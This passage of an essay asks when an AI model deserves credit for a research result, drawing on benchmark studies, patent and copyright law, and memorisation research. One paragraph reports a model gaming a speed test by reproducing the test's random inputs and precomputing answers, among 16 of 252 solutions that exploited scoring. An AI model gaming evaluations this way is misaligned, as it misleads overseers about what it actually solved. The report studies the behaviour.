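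Skill-Mix tested how well models combine skills. Yu and colleagues listed 101 language skills, each with an entry or listing on Wikipedia, and 100 fairly rare topics, such as sewing and duelling. They drew k skills and a topic at random and asked a model to write a short text on that topic using all the skills. Another model graded the text, giving one point for each skill and one each for keeping to the topic, making sense and staying within the length limit. People spot-checked the grades. One task was to write about duelling using a metaphor, a self-serving bias, a statistical syllogism and some everyday physics. In GPT-4's answer, the duellist called victory "as certain as an object's fall to the ground" and blamed any possible defeat on the uneven ground. The researchers needed more than seven minutes on average to do a task with four skills.

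GPT-4 did reasonably well with five skills, while most models of the time struggled with three. With 101 skills there are only about 79 million sets of five, or 7.9 billion once each is paired with one of 100 topics, so the number of combinations alone is much less convincing than with 1,000 skills. Yu and colleagues therefore also estimated how often the skills and topics occur in web text. They concluded that at least a third of GPT-4's correct answers with five skills, and most with six, used a combination absent from its training data. They found no similar evidence for any other model they tested.

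Zhao, Kaur and colleagues (2024) later showed in *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* that models can learn to combine skills from examples. They further trained two small models on 13,957 short texts written by GPT-4, each using one, two or three skills. The texts that combined skills used only 53 literary and rhetorical ones. The researchers then tested the models on combining 48 other skills, from areas such as logic and common sense, which had appeared in these texts only one at a time. Success at combining three of them rose from 4% to 37% for one model and from 8% to 49% for the other.

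When Zhao and colleagues trained the first model on single-skill texts alone, its success with three skills rose only from 4% to 5%, so the earlier gain came from seeing combinations rather than from getting better at each skill. Training on texts with at most three skills also raised the same model's success with four from 1% to 9%. These scores are low and the models are now very old, but the results show that a model can learn a general way of combining skills and apply it to skills it has never seen combined.

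### An unseen combination can still be a routine one

A short text about sewing that contains a metaphor, a red herring and a valid inference may well be the first of its kind, but most people wouldn't call it a discovery. The counting argument is a good answer to the claim that models only repeat what they have read, because it rules out recall, but it doesn't show that the model has done anything difficult.

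The test also leaves out a large part of what makes research hard, which is choosing what to combine. The tester names the skills in the prompt, and the model only has to fit them together. Picking one set out of 8.25 trillion takes about 43 bits of information, and the tester supplies all of them. In mathematics, most sets of five methods fail on a given problem, and nobody tells the solver which set to use. An expert can ignore nearly all of the 8.25 trillion sets, so the real search is much smaller than 43 bits suggests, but that search is what the lenient side means by solving the problem.

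Combinations also vary in how far they depart from their sources. Ricaud and Galushko (2026), in *Can AI agents make law?*, ran 40 debates in which language models played characters and drafted a constitution for a community of AI agents. They used embeddings to measure how far each of the 627 resulting clauses was from human constitutions and from digital-rights law. A right for AI agents to form collective bargaining units was close to both, since it is labour law with a few nouns changed. Clauses that treat restoring an agent to an earlier version as a harm, and require the agent's consent for it, were far from both.

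Ricaud and Galushko classed most of the clauses as combinational in Boden's sense and found no transformational creativity. For example, the drafts mentioned self-modification several times but treated it like human learning and didn't develop the idea further. The embedding distances need some caution because they reflect vocabulary as well as ideas. Including digital-rights law, which also uses computing terms, reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Human law also develops largely by adapting doctrines from other legal systems, so if recombination didn't count, most human lawmakers would have originated very little.

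### What people and models produce on the same tasks

Three studies from 2026 classified or scored the novelty of research ideas from AI systems, and two of them also assessed ideas from people. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) set eight tasks in AI development, such as choosing training data for a language model. The person or model being tested only proposed experiments and interpreted the results, and the same separate coding model ran the experiments for everyone. Each attempt had 40 hours on one graphics chip. The 24 human experts had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, used computing time about 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempts.

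The researchers then had another model, Claude Fable 5.0, sort 540 of the models' final entries, 30 from each of 18 models, into four classes. It sorted all the human entries the same way.

| Class | Meaning | Share of human entries |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned | Follows an existing recipe or obvious standard approach, perhaps with different settings | 20% |
| Composed | Combines known components, each used essentially as published, in a way that does not appear in the literature as a unit | 72% |
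| Modified | Changes the structure of at least one borrowed component | 8% |
| Invented | Contains at least one structural component that does not exist in the literature | 0% |

None of the models' 540 entries counted as invented either. Jaffe and Sherburn also found no inventions in about 1,600 experiments, including failed and rejected ones, from the most successful tenth of runs. Most entries were tuned in runs less than half as efficient as the experts, while most were composed in the better runs. Modified entries were rare until GPT-5.6 Sol, with at most one in 30 for any earlier model. The models that did well succeeded by combining known components, much as the experts did.

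So no expert entry in this sample meets a standard that requires a new component. If a structural change to an old component also counts, 92% of the entries still fail. Someone who accepts this result and says that these experts originated nothing in their 40 hours can no longer use the standard to separate models from people, which was the point of applying it.

The human sample is too small to show that people invent as rarely as models do. If people invented something in a share p of their entries, the chance of seeing no inventions in 24 entries would be (1 − p)²⁴, which stays above 5% until p reaches about 12%. For the 540 model entries, the same calculation gives a limit of about 0.6%. Both figures assume that the entries are independent and the labels are right. The tasks also rewarded a high score within a fixed budget, which gave people and models little reason to try something unheard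 of. Aschieri's vector spaces took two centuries, so a few dozen short attempts were unlikely to produce anything comparable.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Scores*, classified only solutions by models, but their categories show a problem with the idea of a new component. They gave seven models 36 long tasks in AI research and engineering and kept the best of three runs for each model on each task, for a total of 252 solutions. Claude Opus 4.8 sorted these into eight categories. The largest contained 111 solutions that added several known optimisations to a standard approach. Only three solutions still counted as novel after people reviewed the candidates.

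All three novel solutions used familiar components. One task was to ruin an image classifier by changing as few bits of its weights as possible. The model LongCat-2.0 found that a small set of bits formed a bottleneck in the network, whereas most solvers would search for damaging bits one by one. Another model, Kimi K2.7 Code, treated predicting the next frame of a video as estimating how things were moving and shifting the picture to match. Li and colleagues say the novelty lay in insights about the particular task, not in new technical building blocks.

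Under TasteVal's definitions, these solutions would probably count as composed or modified. Li and colleagues list bringing in a technique from another field as a sign of novelty, so the counterexample on distances in the plane might well be novel by their rules, while TasteVal might classify the same proof as composed. We have to decide whether a new use for an old idea counts as a new idea before we ask whether an AI system has had one.

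Sixteen of the 252 solutions exploited the scoring system, more than five times as many as were novel. One task was to compare a million pairs of strings quickly. A model worked out how the test program generated its random pairs, produced the same pairs and computed the answers before the clock started, and then looked them up. As far as anyone knows, that idea was new, but it didn't solve the problem the testers had set, and Li and colleagues ruled that such tricks never count as novel. A new idea is therefore not sufficient for solving a problem, whether or not it is necessary.

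The third study scored novelty instead of sorting solutions into classes. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents look for training methods that reduce faults such as sycophancy, the tendency to give in to a user's mistaken beliefs. They also collected 30 ideas from 28 human researchers, who averaged 2.5 years of experience in AI safety and could spend up to eight hours on each idea. Model judges with web search gave each idea two scores from 1 to 100, one for how much it differed from earlier work and one for how much it would surprise a researcher who knew the literature. On the surprise scale, 21 to 40 means an obvious combination of standard techniques, 41 to 60 is where most solid but incremental publications fall, and 61 to 80 means a synthesis few would think of or a genuinely new component.

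| Winning method or idea | Novelty score, sycophancy | Novelty score, power seeking |
|---|---|---|
| Human researchers | 36 | 41 |
| AI agents | 39 | 42 |
| AI agents required to be novel | 64 | 66 |

On their own, the agents scored about the same as the experts. They also tended to settle on one approach, and 98% of their methods for reducing sycophancy trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. Chen and colleagues then repeated the search for sycophancy and power seeking, but let the agents test a proposal only if a judge rated its surprise above 60. The scores rose well above those of the human ideas. On the benchmarks the agents were targeting, the novel methods did at least as well as the earlier ones. In a separate test of conversational behaviour, the novel method did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy.

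Models may therefore produce few surprising ideas partly because nobody asks for them. The results also show that novelty and success don't always go together. A threshold of 60 would have rejected the human ideas for both faults, and one method that passed it did worse in conversation than its less novel rival.

### How far to trust the labels

All three studies relied on language models to judge novelty, and each is open to a different error. Li and colleagues told their judge to choose an ordinary category whenever it was uncertain, because they thought it worse to call standard work novel than to miss novel work. People then reviewed every solution the judge had marked as novel, but not the solutions it had put in other categories. The count of three is therefore unlikely to be too high, but it may be too low.

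Jaffe and Sherburn's labels depend on a harder judgement, because a component counts as invented only if it doesn't exist anywhere in the literature. The labelling model could take up to 100 steps to search for earlier work on each entry. It might call an old component invented if it missed an obscure paper, or it could find a precedent for almost any component by describing it in general enough terms. The second mistake is the greater concern because the model labelled no components as invented. Jaffe and Sherburn report no human check of these labels.

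Chen and colleagues averaged six scores, two from each of three judges. Averaging reduces random error but not a bias that all the judges share, and all three were Claude models, as were the agents whose ideas they judged. The agents could also resubmit rejected proposals without limit until Claude Sonnet 5, one of the three novelty judges, rated one surprising enough. Some of the rise from about 40 to about 65 may therefore reflect what Sonnet 5 rates as surprising rather than what researchers would.

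The comparisons between people and models are probably more reliable than the absolute numbers, because a judge that is too strict or too generous may err the same way on both. Human experts could check this by relabelling a sample of entries without knowing whether a person or a model wrote each one.

Better labels would still leave a gap in the lenient version. "Composed" covers both a combination that any competent researcher would have tried almost immediately and one that specialists had missed for fifty years. Both are historically new combinations of known components, but they differ in how obvious they would have been to a skilled person who already knew all the parts.

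## The view that the measure is what others with the same knowledge could do

On this view, a solver contributed something of its own to the extent that a competent peer with the same knowledge, hints and time would not have found the solution. A researcher who tries a combination that any competent researcher would have tried almost immediately therefore adds very little.

This makes credit a matter of degree. Let q be the chance that such a peer would reach the solution. One way to put a number on the solver's contribution is

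own contribution in bits = log₂(1 / q)

The contribution is 0 bits if every peer would have succeeded, 1 bit if half would have, and about 10 bits if one in 1,000 would have. This is only an illustration, like the value of a hint in bits.

The definition works well in cases that are difficult for the other baselines. If a model has memorised a proof, the peer knows it too and would also write it out, so the model gets no credit. The same applies to a model that was given an outline. Evaluators also don't have to decide whether a textbook theorem "matches" a solution, only whether a peer who knew the theorem would have seen how to apply it. Richard Schwartz made this kind of judgement when he expected a good graduate student who knew his earlier proof to solve his First Proof problem fairly quickly.

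The weakness is that q describes what people would have done in a situation that never arose. Patent examiners and judges regularly have to estimate something similar, and they have developed the idea further than anyone else.

### Novelty, obviousness and inventorship in patent law

US patent law requires that an invention be new and not have been obvious, and separately requires that the application name whoever invented it.

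To judge novelty, a patent examiner looks for a single earlier document that discloses every element of the claimed invention. It doesn't matter whether the inventor had seen the document. In 1986 a US appeals court held that one doctoral thesis, catalogued in a university library in Freiburg, was enough to defeat a patent application. The rule resembles the requirement that a solution be absent from the training data, but it concerns the public record rather than what a particular solver read.

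Under patent law, a new invention can't be patented if a person of ordinary skill in the field would have found it obvious at the time. The leading case is *KSR v. Teleflex*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 2007. Teleflex held rights to a patent on an adjustable car pedal with an electronic sensor mounted on a fixed pivot. Adjustable pedals and electronic sensors both existed already, and carmakers were moving to electronic throttles. The Court held that the combination was obvious. It reasoned that combining familiar elements by known methods is likely to be obvious when the results are predictable, and that the person of ordinary skill is "a person of ordinary creativity, not an automaton". But it accepted that nearly all inventions combine things already known, so a combination of old parts can still be patented if skilled people would not have expected it to work or had no reason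 to try it.

Judges assume this imaginary person knows all the relevant earlier work. In 1966 a US court pictured an inventor in his workshop with the earlier documents hanging on the walls. No human inventor has worked like that, but a language model comes fairly close.

Obviousness does not depend on how the inventor arrived at the invention. By statute, "the manner in which the invention was made" cannot count against patentability, so an invention made by accident can be patented as easily as one that took ten years of work. Who did the thinking matters for inventorship. An inventor is someone who conceived the invention, which means they formed a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working invention.

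In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), a US appeals court held that only a human can be an inventor. In February 2024, the US Patent and Trademark Office issued guidance that used the test for joint inventors to decide whether a person working with an AI system had contributed enough. The office withdrew that approach in November 2025 and issued new guidance, which treats AI systems as tools, like laboratory equipment, and applies the ordinary test of conception whether or not the inventor used AI. Someone who only states a problem and receives the complete invention from a model therefore seems to have conceived nothing. Because the model can't be the inventor either, the invention may have no legal inventor.

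The distinctions from patent law are useful in mathematics too, even though nobody can patent a theorem. A proof can be new but obvious, and a surprising proof can be found by luck. The lack of a legal inventor reflects a decision about who can hold patents, so it doesn't show that the model did nothing.

### Chollet's measure of intelligence

The AI researcher François Chollet tried to take knowledge into account in a different way in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He objected to judging a system's intelligence by its skill at a task, because developers can buy almost any level of skill with enough built-in knowledge or training data. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Leaving out some weights, his formula is

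intelligence = the average over many tasks of generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

Priors are whatever part of a solution the system had before it began to learn the task, and experience is the relevant information it receives while learning. Generalisation difficulty is the part of the solution missing from even the best solution to the training examples. Chollet measures all three relative to the length of the shortest program that would solve the task.

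For example, suppose two systems take the same course and reach the same skill on a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.4. The first system's priors supplied 30% of what the solution needs and the course supplied 30%, so it scores 0.4 / 0.6, or about 0.67. The second system's priors supplied only 10% and the course again supplied 30%, so it scores 0.4 / 0.4, or 1. The second system is more intelligent on this measure because it reached the same skill with less help from its priors.

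Only relevant information counts, so a model attempting a proof isn't penalized for having read millions of recipes. But a model that has read nearly everything has read something relevant to almost any task people can name. Its training counts as experience if "the system" means the learning procedure, and as priors if it means the finished model. Either way, the training increases the denominator, so high skill is little evidence of intelligence.

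Chollet's test, ARC, uses puzzles that depend as little as possible on learned facts. In the original version, a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Guo (2026), in *Evaluating mathematical merit*, reports that leading AI systems scored about 90–93% on the second version, ARC-AGI-2, against a human average of about 66%. On ARC-AGI-3, which is interactive, they scored about 8–30 on a scale where 100 is the human level. This suggests that models were still much worse than people at learning an unfamiliar task while doing it.

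Chollet's measure rates a system over many tasks, but credit for a proof concerns one solution, and a slow learner can still be the one who finds it. The measure therefore doesn't show that the models' proofs belong to somebody else. Its formula still suggests checking how much of a single proof the solver's reading had already supplied. Nobody can calculate this exactly, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program that performs a given task.

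### No human peer has read as much

The peer definition requires someone with the same knowledge as the model, and no such person exists. A specialist knows much less overall, so when a model beats her we can't easily tell whether it reasoned better or had read more. In the first round of First Proof, for example, a model beat Tamara Kolda's own method with an idea that she later found in an existing paper. The model did something that an expert had not done, but it may have done very little beyond what someone who had just read that paper could do.

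We could instead imagine a person of ordinary ability who had read everything, as judges do in patent cases. This person would have the right knowledge, but we can't watch them work, and experts who guess what that person would do have already seen the answer. The Supreme Court warned about this kind of hindsight in *KSR*.

Other models are perhaps the best peers available, because they have probably been trained on much of the same text and researchers can give them identical problems and budgets. In the spring of 2026, Daniel Litt wondered why models trained on so much text weren't already making big discoveries, and within months newer models were making them. The newer models had presumably not been trained on vastly more of the published literature than their predecessors, so most of the improvement probably came from what they could do with it. The evidence would be stronger if the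 companies published their training data, because a new model may also have been trained on problems like the ones it later solved.

Comparing a system with other models measures something slightly different from comparing it with human specialists. A proof that only one model can find may be routine for a good specialist, and specialists may all be unable to find a proof that every model can.

### Neglected problems and hard ones

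The usual evidence that peers could not have solved a problem is that they hadn't already solved it. Patent courts similarly reason that an invention was probably not obvious if an industry had needed it for years and others had tried and failed to make it. But such evidence is good only if people really tried to solve the problem.

Suppose a competent number theorist has a 20% chance of solving a problem in a week. If ten of them have each spent a week on it, the chance that it is still open is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If fifty have, the chance is about 0.001%. If nobody has, the problem can stay open for half a century without being hard.

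Many of Erdős's problems seem to have been like this. He scattered them over more than a thousand papers, and Quanta Magazine reports that Bloom built his website partly in the hope that modern methods would clear away the obscure ones and leave "a core of interesting, difficult problems". Adamczewski and Bloom say that many of the problems AI solved had been forgotten until the site revived interest in them, and that solving them took only small changes to familiar methods. They make an exception for three problems, including the one about distances in the plane, that mathematicians had already tackled in many papers.

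Effort can also go in the wrong direction. Most mathematicians believed Erdős's conjecture about distances, and in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* the Harvard mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood thought this had probably limited their progress. So it matters whether we ask what peers *could* or *would* have done. Experts may have been able to find the counterexample, in which case the model's contribution was to look for one. Looking counts as a contribution only if the measure is what experts would have done.

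FrontierMath Erdős, the benchmark that gave five models 68 open problems each, was designed to avoid neglected problems. Bloom chose the problems in advance from the 652 open problems on his website, selecting those that seemed hardest and most interesting. Each had to be a problem whose solution by a human would be worth a paper in a high-level journal. Adamczewski and Bloom report the result for every problem, so nobody can pick out the successes afterwards.

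In the main test, only GPT-6 Astra solved any of the problems. It solved two, at a cost of roughly $10,000 each, including the failed attempts. Adamczewski and Bloom also ran extra attempts with Astra, using bigger budgets and varied settings, which brought the total to five.

| Erdős problem | What it is about | Result | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | How small the numbers in a set can be if all its subsets have different sums | Disproved | 2 of 4 |
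| 74 | Whether networks that are very nearly two-colourable can need infinitely many colours | Disproved | 6 of 6 |
| 126 | How many primes must divide the sums of pairs from a set of numbers | Proved | 4 of 4 |
| 548 | How many links force a network to contain every tree of a given size | Proved | 1 of 3 |
| 571 | How fast the number of links can grow in networks that avoid a given pattern | Proved | 1 of 3 |

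All the attempts together cost more than $220,000. Astra made at least two full attempts at 56 of the 63 remaining problems and failed every time.

These results are good evidence that Astra can do things that competent people had not managed. Problem 1 dates from 1931, and Erdős called it "perhaps my first serious problem". Astra also compares well with the other models, which had the same library of papers and the same limits. But the benchmark included no human specialists working under those limits, and Adamczewski and Bloom accept that a famous problem may be solved by a small change to existing methods that everyone had missed. The proof for Problem 548, a conjecture from 1962, turned out to be "surprisingly short and elegant".

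A short proof can still be very hard to find, so it helps to know what experts expected before they saw it. *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were* (Gasarch, 2026) gives an example from OpenAI's October 2026 results. The question is how many colours it takes to colour the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart share a colour. In 2018 Aubrey de Grey showed that four aren't enough by finding a set of 1,581 points that needs five. When Gasarch heard that a model had shown that five aren't enough either, he assumed it had searched cleverly for a bigger set.

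The model had instead proved that any such colouring with five colours would lead to another one whose colours are spread over the plane in a more orderly, measurable way, and that no colouring of that second kind exists. Mathematicians had studied measurable colourings before, but Gasarch says that using them to obtain a result about all colourings was new. His wrong guess is only one person's, but it is better evidence about what peers would have tried than an opinion formed after reading the proof. (The result also refutes one of the 68 conjectures in FrontierMath Erdős, that the number of colours is exactly five.)

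### When two solvers find the same thing

If two solvers independently find a result at almost the same time, this suggests that anyone with the same knowledge could have found it. Several AI results from 2026 seem to fit this pattern, but the inference needs care.

The closest pair came from quantum cryptography. Unclonable encryption aims to encrypt a message so that nobody can split it into two copies that can both be read once the key is known. Scientific American's *Two research efforts gave AI the same open problem* reports that two papers proving the same result were submitted three hours and 18 minutes apart, one by Seyoon Ragavan, a PhD student at MIT, and the other by Prabhanjan Ananth and Amit Sahai, two professors in California. Both papers credited OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra with the core ideas. Ragavan let the model work for two hours at a time and redirected it when necessary,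 while Ananth and Sahai used a custom system in which models propose and criticise solutions.

This was not much of a coincidence, because Ragavan and Sahai had heard the question at the same institute earlier that month and gave it to the same model. Like Astra's six disproofs of problem 74, two successes by one model show that the model could solve the problem fairly reliably, but not that others with the same knowledge could. Ragavan had tried the problem himself a couple of years earlier and failed.

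There is better evidence that others were close to the result. In 2019, Anne Broadbent helped introduce the modern framework for the subject and, with several collaborators, published essentially the same construction. The new papers added a proof that it gave the stronger security people wanted. She said this was "an obvious thing to look into" in hindsight, though it may still have been hard to prove.

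The refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, in October 2026, came from different companies' models. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a standard problem in computer science. One has a list of conditions, each of which offers three alternatives, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true", and has to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables meets them all. With n variables there are 2ⁿ choices. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed that for some fixed number c above zero, every algorithm needs at least about 2^(cn) steps in the worst case. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI's algorithm has a running time whose main factor is

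2^O(n × log log n / √(log n))

For large n, the exponent eventually falls below cn for every fixed c above zero, so the hypothesis is false.

Anthropic published its own refutation within days. In the provenance statement of *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), it says that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input, and that OpenAI's work was independent and concurrent. Because OpenAI's paper came out after that date, the model couldn't have copied it.

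Dates don't rule out every connection. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI started its work on the Navier–Stokes equations after its researchers heard rumours that someone had solved two other famous problems. Such a rumour can lead two companies to attempt the same kind of problem in the same month, even if it contains no mathematics.

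Some overlap is also likely by chance when companies try thousands of problems. Fortnow (2026) notes in *Open No More* that OpenAI's model solved under 10% of the problems it received for the release of 6 October. If two models each solved 372 of the same 4,000 problems, and which ones they solved was unrelated, they would still have about 372 × 372 / 4,000 ≈ 35 in common on average. So one shared result doesn't show that the result was easy, even for models.

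People often make the same discovery at the same time too. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. Computational Complexity's *AI and Intro Theory* (2025) mentions a case from complexity theory. In the late 1980s, Neil Immerman and Róbert Szelepcsényi each proved that a certain kind of memory-limited computation can recognise "no" answers as well as "yes" answers, which had been an open question for more than twenty years. They shared a major prize, and nobody concluded that the problem had been easy or that neither man had solved it.

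Patent courts are similarly cautious, treating near-simultaneous invention as possible evidence of obviousness but not as proof. The US long had a procedure for deciding which of two rival inventors came first, and that procedure would have had little use if simultaneous inventions were always obvious.

A double discovery shows that at least two solvers could reach the result, not that an ordinary competent peer could. Specialists had known the literature relevant to the Exponential Time Hypothesis for years without refuting it. The two models seem to have shared something besides what they had read, most likely their growing ability. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reports that a simpler proof appeared about a month later, but the people who found that proof already knew that the hypothesis was false.

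### Subtracting what AI can do from human work

Qi Guo, a mathematician at Renmin University of China, applies the peer comparison to human authors, whereas most people use it to decide how much credit a model deserves. When judging a paper as a human contribution, he would subtract every part that standard AI tools can reproduce, "even if a human happened to perform that component manually". What remains might be the choice of problem, a decisive observation, a new concept or the organisation of a theory. He compares AI to high-speed rail, which lets mathematicians travel further but doesn't determine their destination.

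Guo would apply the same baseline to every paper, because he thinks nobody can reliably tell from the prose whether an author used AI. A uniform baseline has a considerable advantage over relying on disclosure, because disclosures may become less reliable. Fortnow (2026), in *How Will We Judge?*, expects that once universities use disclosures to judge researchers, people will write them carefully and perhaps misleadingly. He recommends hiring guidelines from a group of theorists, who would consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards and check how thoroughly the candidate understands them.

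The rule in effect puts AI in the place of patent law's person of ordinary skill. The law professor Ryan Abbott foresaw this in *Everything Is Obvious* (2019), arguing that machines would come to set the standard for obviousness and that almost everything would eventually be judged obvious. Guo's rule has the same tendency, since the residue shrinks with every new model. Judging older work fairly would require fixing the baseline at the date of the paper, as patent law does with the date of the application.

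It is also unclear what counts as being able to reproduce a result. Astra proved the conjecture in problem 571 in one of three attempts, and the successful one cost $617. Anyone applying the test would have to decide whether that is enough to say a standard tool can prove it, and how much of the problem's formulation the tool may receive. Once a paper is public, a model may reproduce its argument because it has read the paper, so the test would need a model whose training ended before the paper was published and which can't search the web.

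Guo's rule may still be a sensible way to decide which research to reward, since there is less reason to pay people for work that a machine can do cheaply. It is less convincing as an account of who solved what. If a student works out a lemma by hand and a chatbot could also have proved it, she gets no credit under the rule, even though she proved it herself.

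## The view that the model's own reasoning must have produced the solution

On this view, whether a model originated a solution depends on how it reached the answer. The model originated it if its own reasoning about the problem produced it, but not if the model recalled or copied it. A student who works out her own lemma deserves credit for it because she did the reasoning, and the same standard can apply to models.

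A model that worked out a proof without using the copy in its training data therefore still gets credit. A model that recites a proof gets none, even if nobody gave it a hint, and neither does Block's machine, which retrieves its replies from stored conversations. The solution doesn't have to be historically new or hard for peers, so Ramanujan gets credit for the results he rediscovered.

Reinforcement learning creates an awkward case for this view. Suppose a model finds a proof during training, receives a reward for it, and later writes out the same proof from memory instead of working it out again. A mathematician who writes out a theorem she proved last year is still the one who proved it, and it seems right to treat the model the same way. Recall should disqualify a model only if the reasoning it recalls was someone else's.

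### Success because of ability

Philosophers have developed a similar idea to explain what knowledge is. Someone who guesses the right answer doesn't know it. Greco (2004), in *Knowledge as Credit for True Belief*, argues that when we say a person knows something, we give them credit for getting it right through their own abilities and not through "dumb luck, or blind chance". He compares this with the credit we give a baseball player who sprints, leaps and makes a diving catch. If the player had tripped and the ball had happened to drop into his glove, he would still have caught it, but not because he was good at catching.

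Every success has many causes, and Greco decides which one counts by using an idea from the philosopher Joel Feinberg's work on blame. When we call something "the" cause of an event, we pick out the cause that stands out, often because it is abnormal. Sparks explain a fire in most buildings, but not in a welding shop, where there are always sparks. Training is always among the causes of a model's answer. It doesn't normally stand out, because every solver has had some education, but a stored copy of the proof the model was asked for would stand out.

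Jennifer Lackey's *Why we don't deserve credit for everything we know* (2007) objects to the theory, arguing that people can know things without deserving credit for them. In her best-known example, Morris arrives at Chicago's railway station and asks the first adult he sees for directions to the Sears Tower. The passer-by, who knows the city extremely well, tells him that it is two blocks east. Morris now knows where the tower is, but he is right because of the passer-by's abilities and hardly at all because of his own.

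The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Epistemology* describes the replies. Ernest Sosa gives Morris partial credit, comparing him to a quarterback whose pass becomes a touchdown thanks to the whole team. Greco says people can share credit as long as each one's abilities are appropriately involved. Lackey answers that a standard loose enough to credit Morris would also credit people who are right by luck.

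This is a serious problem for a theory of knowledge, but it helps a theory of who solved a problem. Morris knows where the tower is, though he didn't find it himself. A model that learned a proof from a paper may likewise know the proof without having originated it. Lackey also imagined someone born with a true belief supplied by natural selection, and argued that such a person would deserve no credit for it. One could say the same of a proof that training put directly into the weights, but it doesn't follow for a conclusion that the model reaches by reasoning from what training supplied.

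### Independent creation and subconscious copying

Copyright infringement also depends on how a work was produced. If two people write the same tune and neither copied the other, neither has infringed. In a 1936 case, an American judge said that someone who had never known Keats's "Ode on a Grecian Urn" and somehow composed it afresh would be its author. According to a later ruling in *Repp v. Webber*, a court dismissed a songwriter's claim against Andrew Lloyd Webber in 1994 partly because the songwriter had not contradicted the evidence of independent creation. An appeals court reversed the dismissal, but the rule that independent creation is not infringement is standard.

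A federal court in New York decided the more instructive case, *Bright Tunes Music Corp. v. Harrisongs Music, Ltd*, in 1976. "He's So Fine", a 1963 hit for the Chiffons, repeats one short phrase four times and then another four times. Neither phrase was new, but experts on both sides agreed that the pattern was highly unusual. George Harrison's "My Sweet Lord" uses the first phrase four times and the second three times, with the same harmonies and the same small ornamental note in the same place. Harrison testified that the song grew out of chords he was playing backstage in Copenhagen.

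The judge believed that Harrison had not copied on purpose, but still found infringement. He concluded that the combination had pleased Harrison because "his subconscious knew it already had worked" in a song that he didn't consciously remember. So a solver can copy without knowing it, which is the possibility Feng and colleagues meant by "subconscious plagiarism" in models.

The judge couldn't inspect Harrison's memory. He inferred the route from two facts: Harrison had heard the earlier song, and the two songs were almost identical. The first kind of evidence is nearly useless for a model that has read most of the internet, because it has had access to almost everything. Similarity then has to carry the argument, and some similarities are better evidence than others. Two proofs may share a step simply because every short proof needs it. An arbitrary detail, like the ornamental note or the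 labels B, T, D and H in one system's answer to Schwartz's problem, is much harder to explain without copying. (Copyright protects the expression of an idea and not the idea itself, so the law would not settle who deserves credit for a proof even if its account of copying were perfect.)

### The removal test

Nobody could raise George Harrison again without letting him hear the Chiffons. Researchers can do something like this with a model, by training it again without a particular text. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, turned the idea into a measure. For a training text x,

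counterfactual memorisation of x = (average performance on x of models trained with x) − (average performance on x of models trained without x)

The researchers trained 400 small models on each of three collections of about two million documents, giving each model a random quarter of the collection. Any given document was therefore in the training data of about 100 models and missing from that of about 300, so the same 400 models could provide a score for every document in the collection. The score was the share of a document's tokens predicted correctly by models that had trained on it, minus the share predicted correctly by models that had not. A news item written in capital letters scored 0.65, a difference of 65 percentage points. Near-identical reports about stock options scored about 0.04, because a model could predict one of them from the others.

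For a proof, performance could be the share of attempts in which the model solves the problem. Suppose models whose training data includes a copy of the proof succeed 90% of the time.

- **Models trained without the copy succeed 85% of the time.** The difference is 5 points, so the copy hardly mattered.
- **Models trained without the copy succeed 2% of the time.** The difference is 88 points, so the copy did nearly all the work.

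In the first case, at least 5 of every 90 successes depended on the copy, or about 6%. At most 15 did, or about 17%, because models without the copy fail only 15% of the time. In the second case, at least 88 of every 90 successes depended on the copy, or about 98%.

Duplicates can mislead the test. Zhang and colleagues found that texts with many near-copies in the data tended to have low scores, since removing one copy leaves the rest. The proof that there are infinitely many primes would therefore score low even if a model had memorised it. A fair test has to remove every copy, including paraphrases and translations, which again raises the question of what counts as a match. Researchers don't have to answer that question in advance. They can remove the exact copies first, then the paraphrases, then closely related texts, and see when the model stops succeeding. *Counterfactual Influence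 as a Distributional Quantity* (2025) makes the related proposal of studying how every training text affects the item, not just how the item affects itself.

More fundamentally, the test measures whether the model needed the copy, not whether it used it. A pupil who could have solved a problem may still have copied the answer, and a model that succeeds 85% of the time without the copy may recite the copy whenever it has one. Success without the copy therefore shows that models of this kind can solve the problem, but not that a model trained with the copy solved it by reasoning.

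A large difference is ambiguous too. The models trained on the proof may have recited it, or they may have learned a method from it that they could not have learned from any other text. Researchers can distinguish these explanations by testing both groups of models on other problems that need the same method. If removing the proof hurts performance only on the problem it solves, the models trained on it were probably reciting. If removing it also hurts performance on the other problems, those models had learned something more general.

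### Estimating influence without retraining

Zhang and colleagues could train 400 models because each had only about 112 million weights. The largest models take weeks or months to train, and anyone who doesn't know which text mattered would have to repeat the training once for every text. *Influence functions*, which statisticians introduced in the 1970s, estimate the effect of each text without retraining the model.

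A very simple "model", the average of 100 numbers, shows the idea. Suppose the average is 10 and one of the numbers is 30. Removing the 30 lowers the average to 970/99, or about 9.80, so the 30 had raised it by about 0.20. The shortcut estimates this effect without recalculating the average. The 30 is 20 above the average and has a hundredth of the total weight, so the estimate is 20/100 = 0.20, which is nearly right.

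For a language model, the procedure has four steps:

1. Choose the answer to explain, and calculate how a tiny change to each weight would make that answer more likely.
2. Do the same for a training document. This gives the direction in which the document pulled the weights.
3. Adjust for resistance. Some weights can move freely, while moving others would spoil the model's predictions of many other documents.
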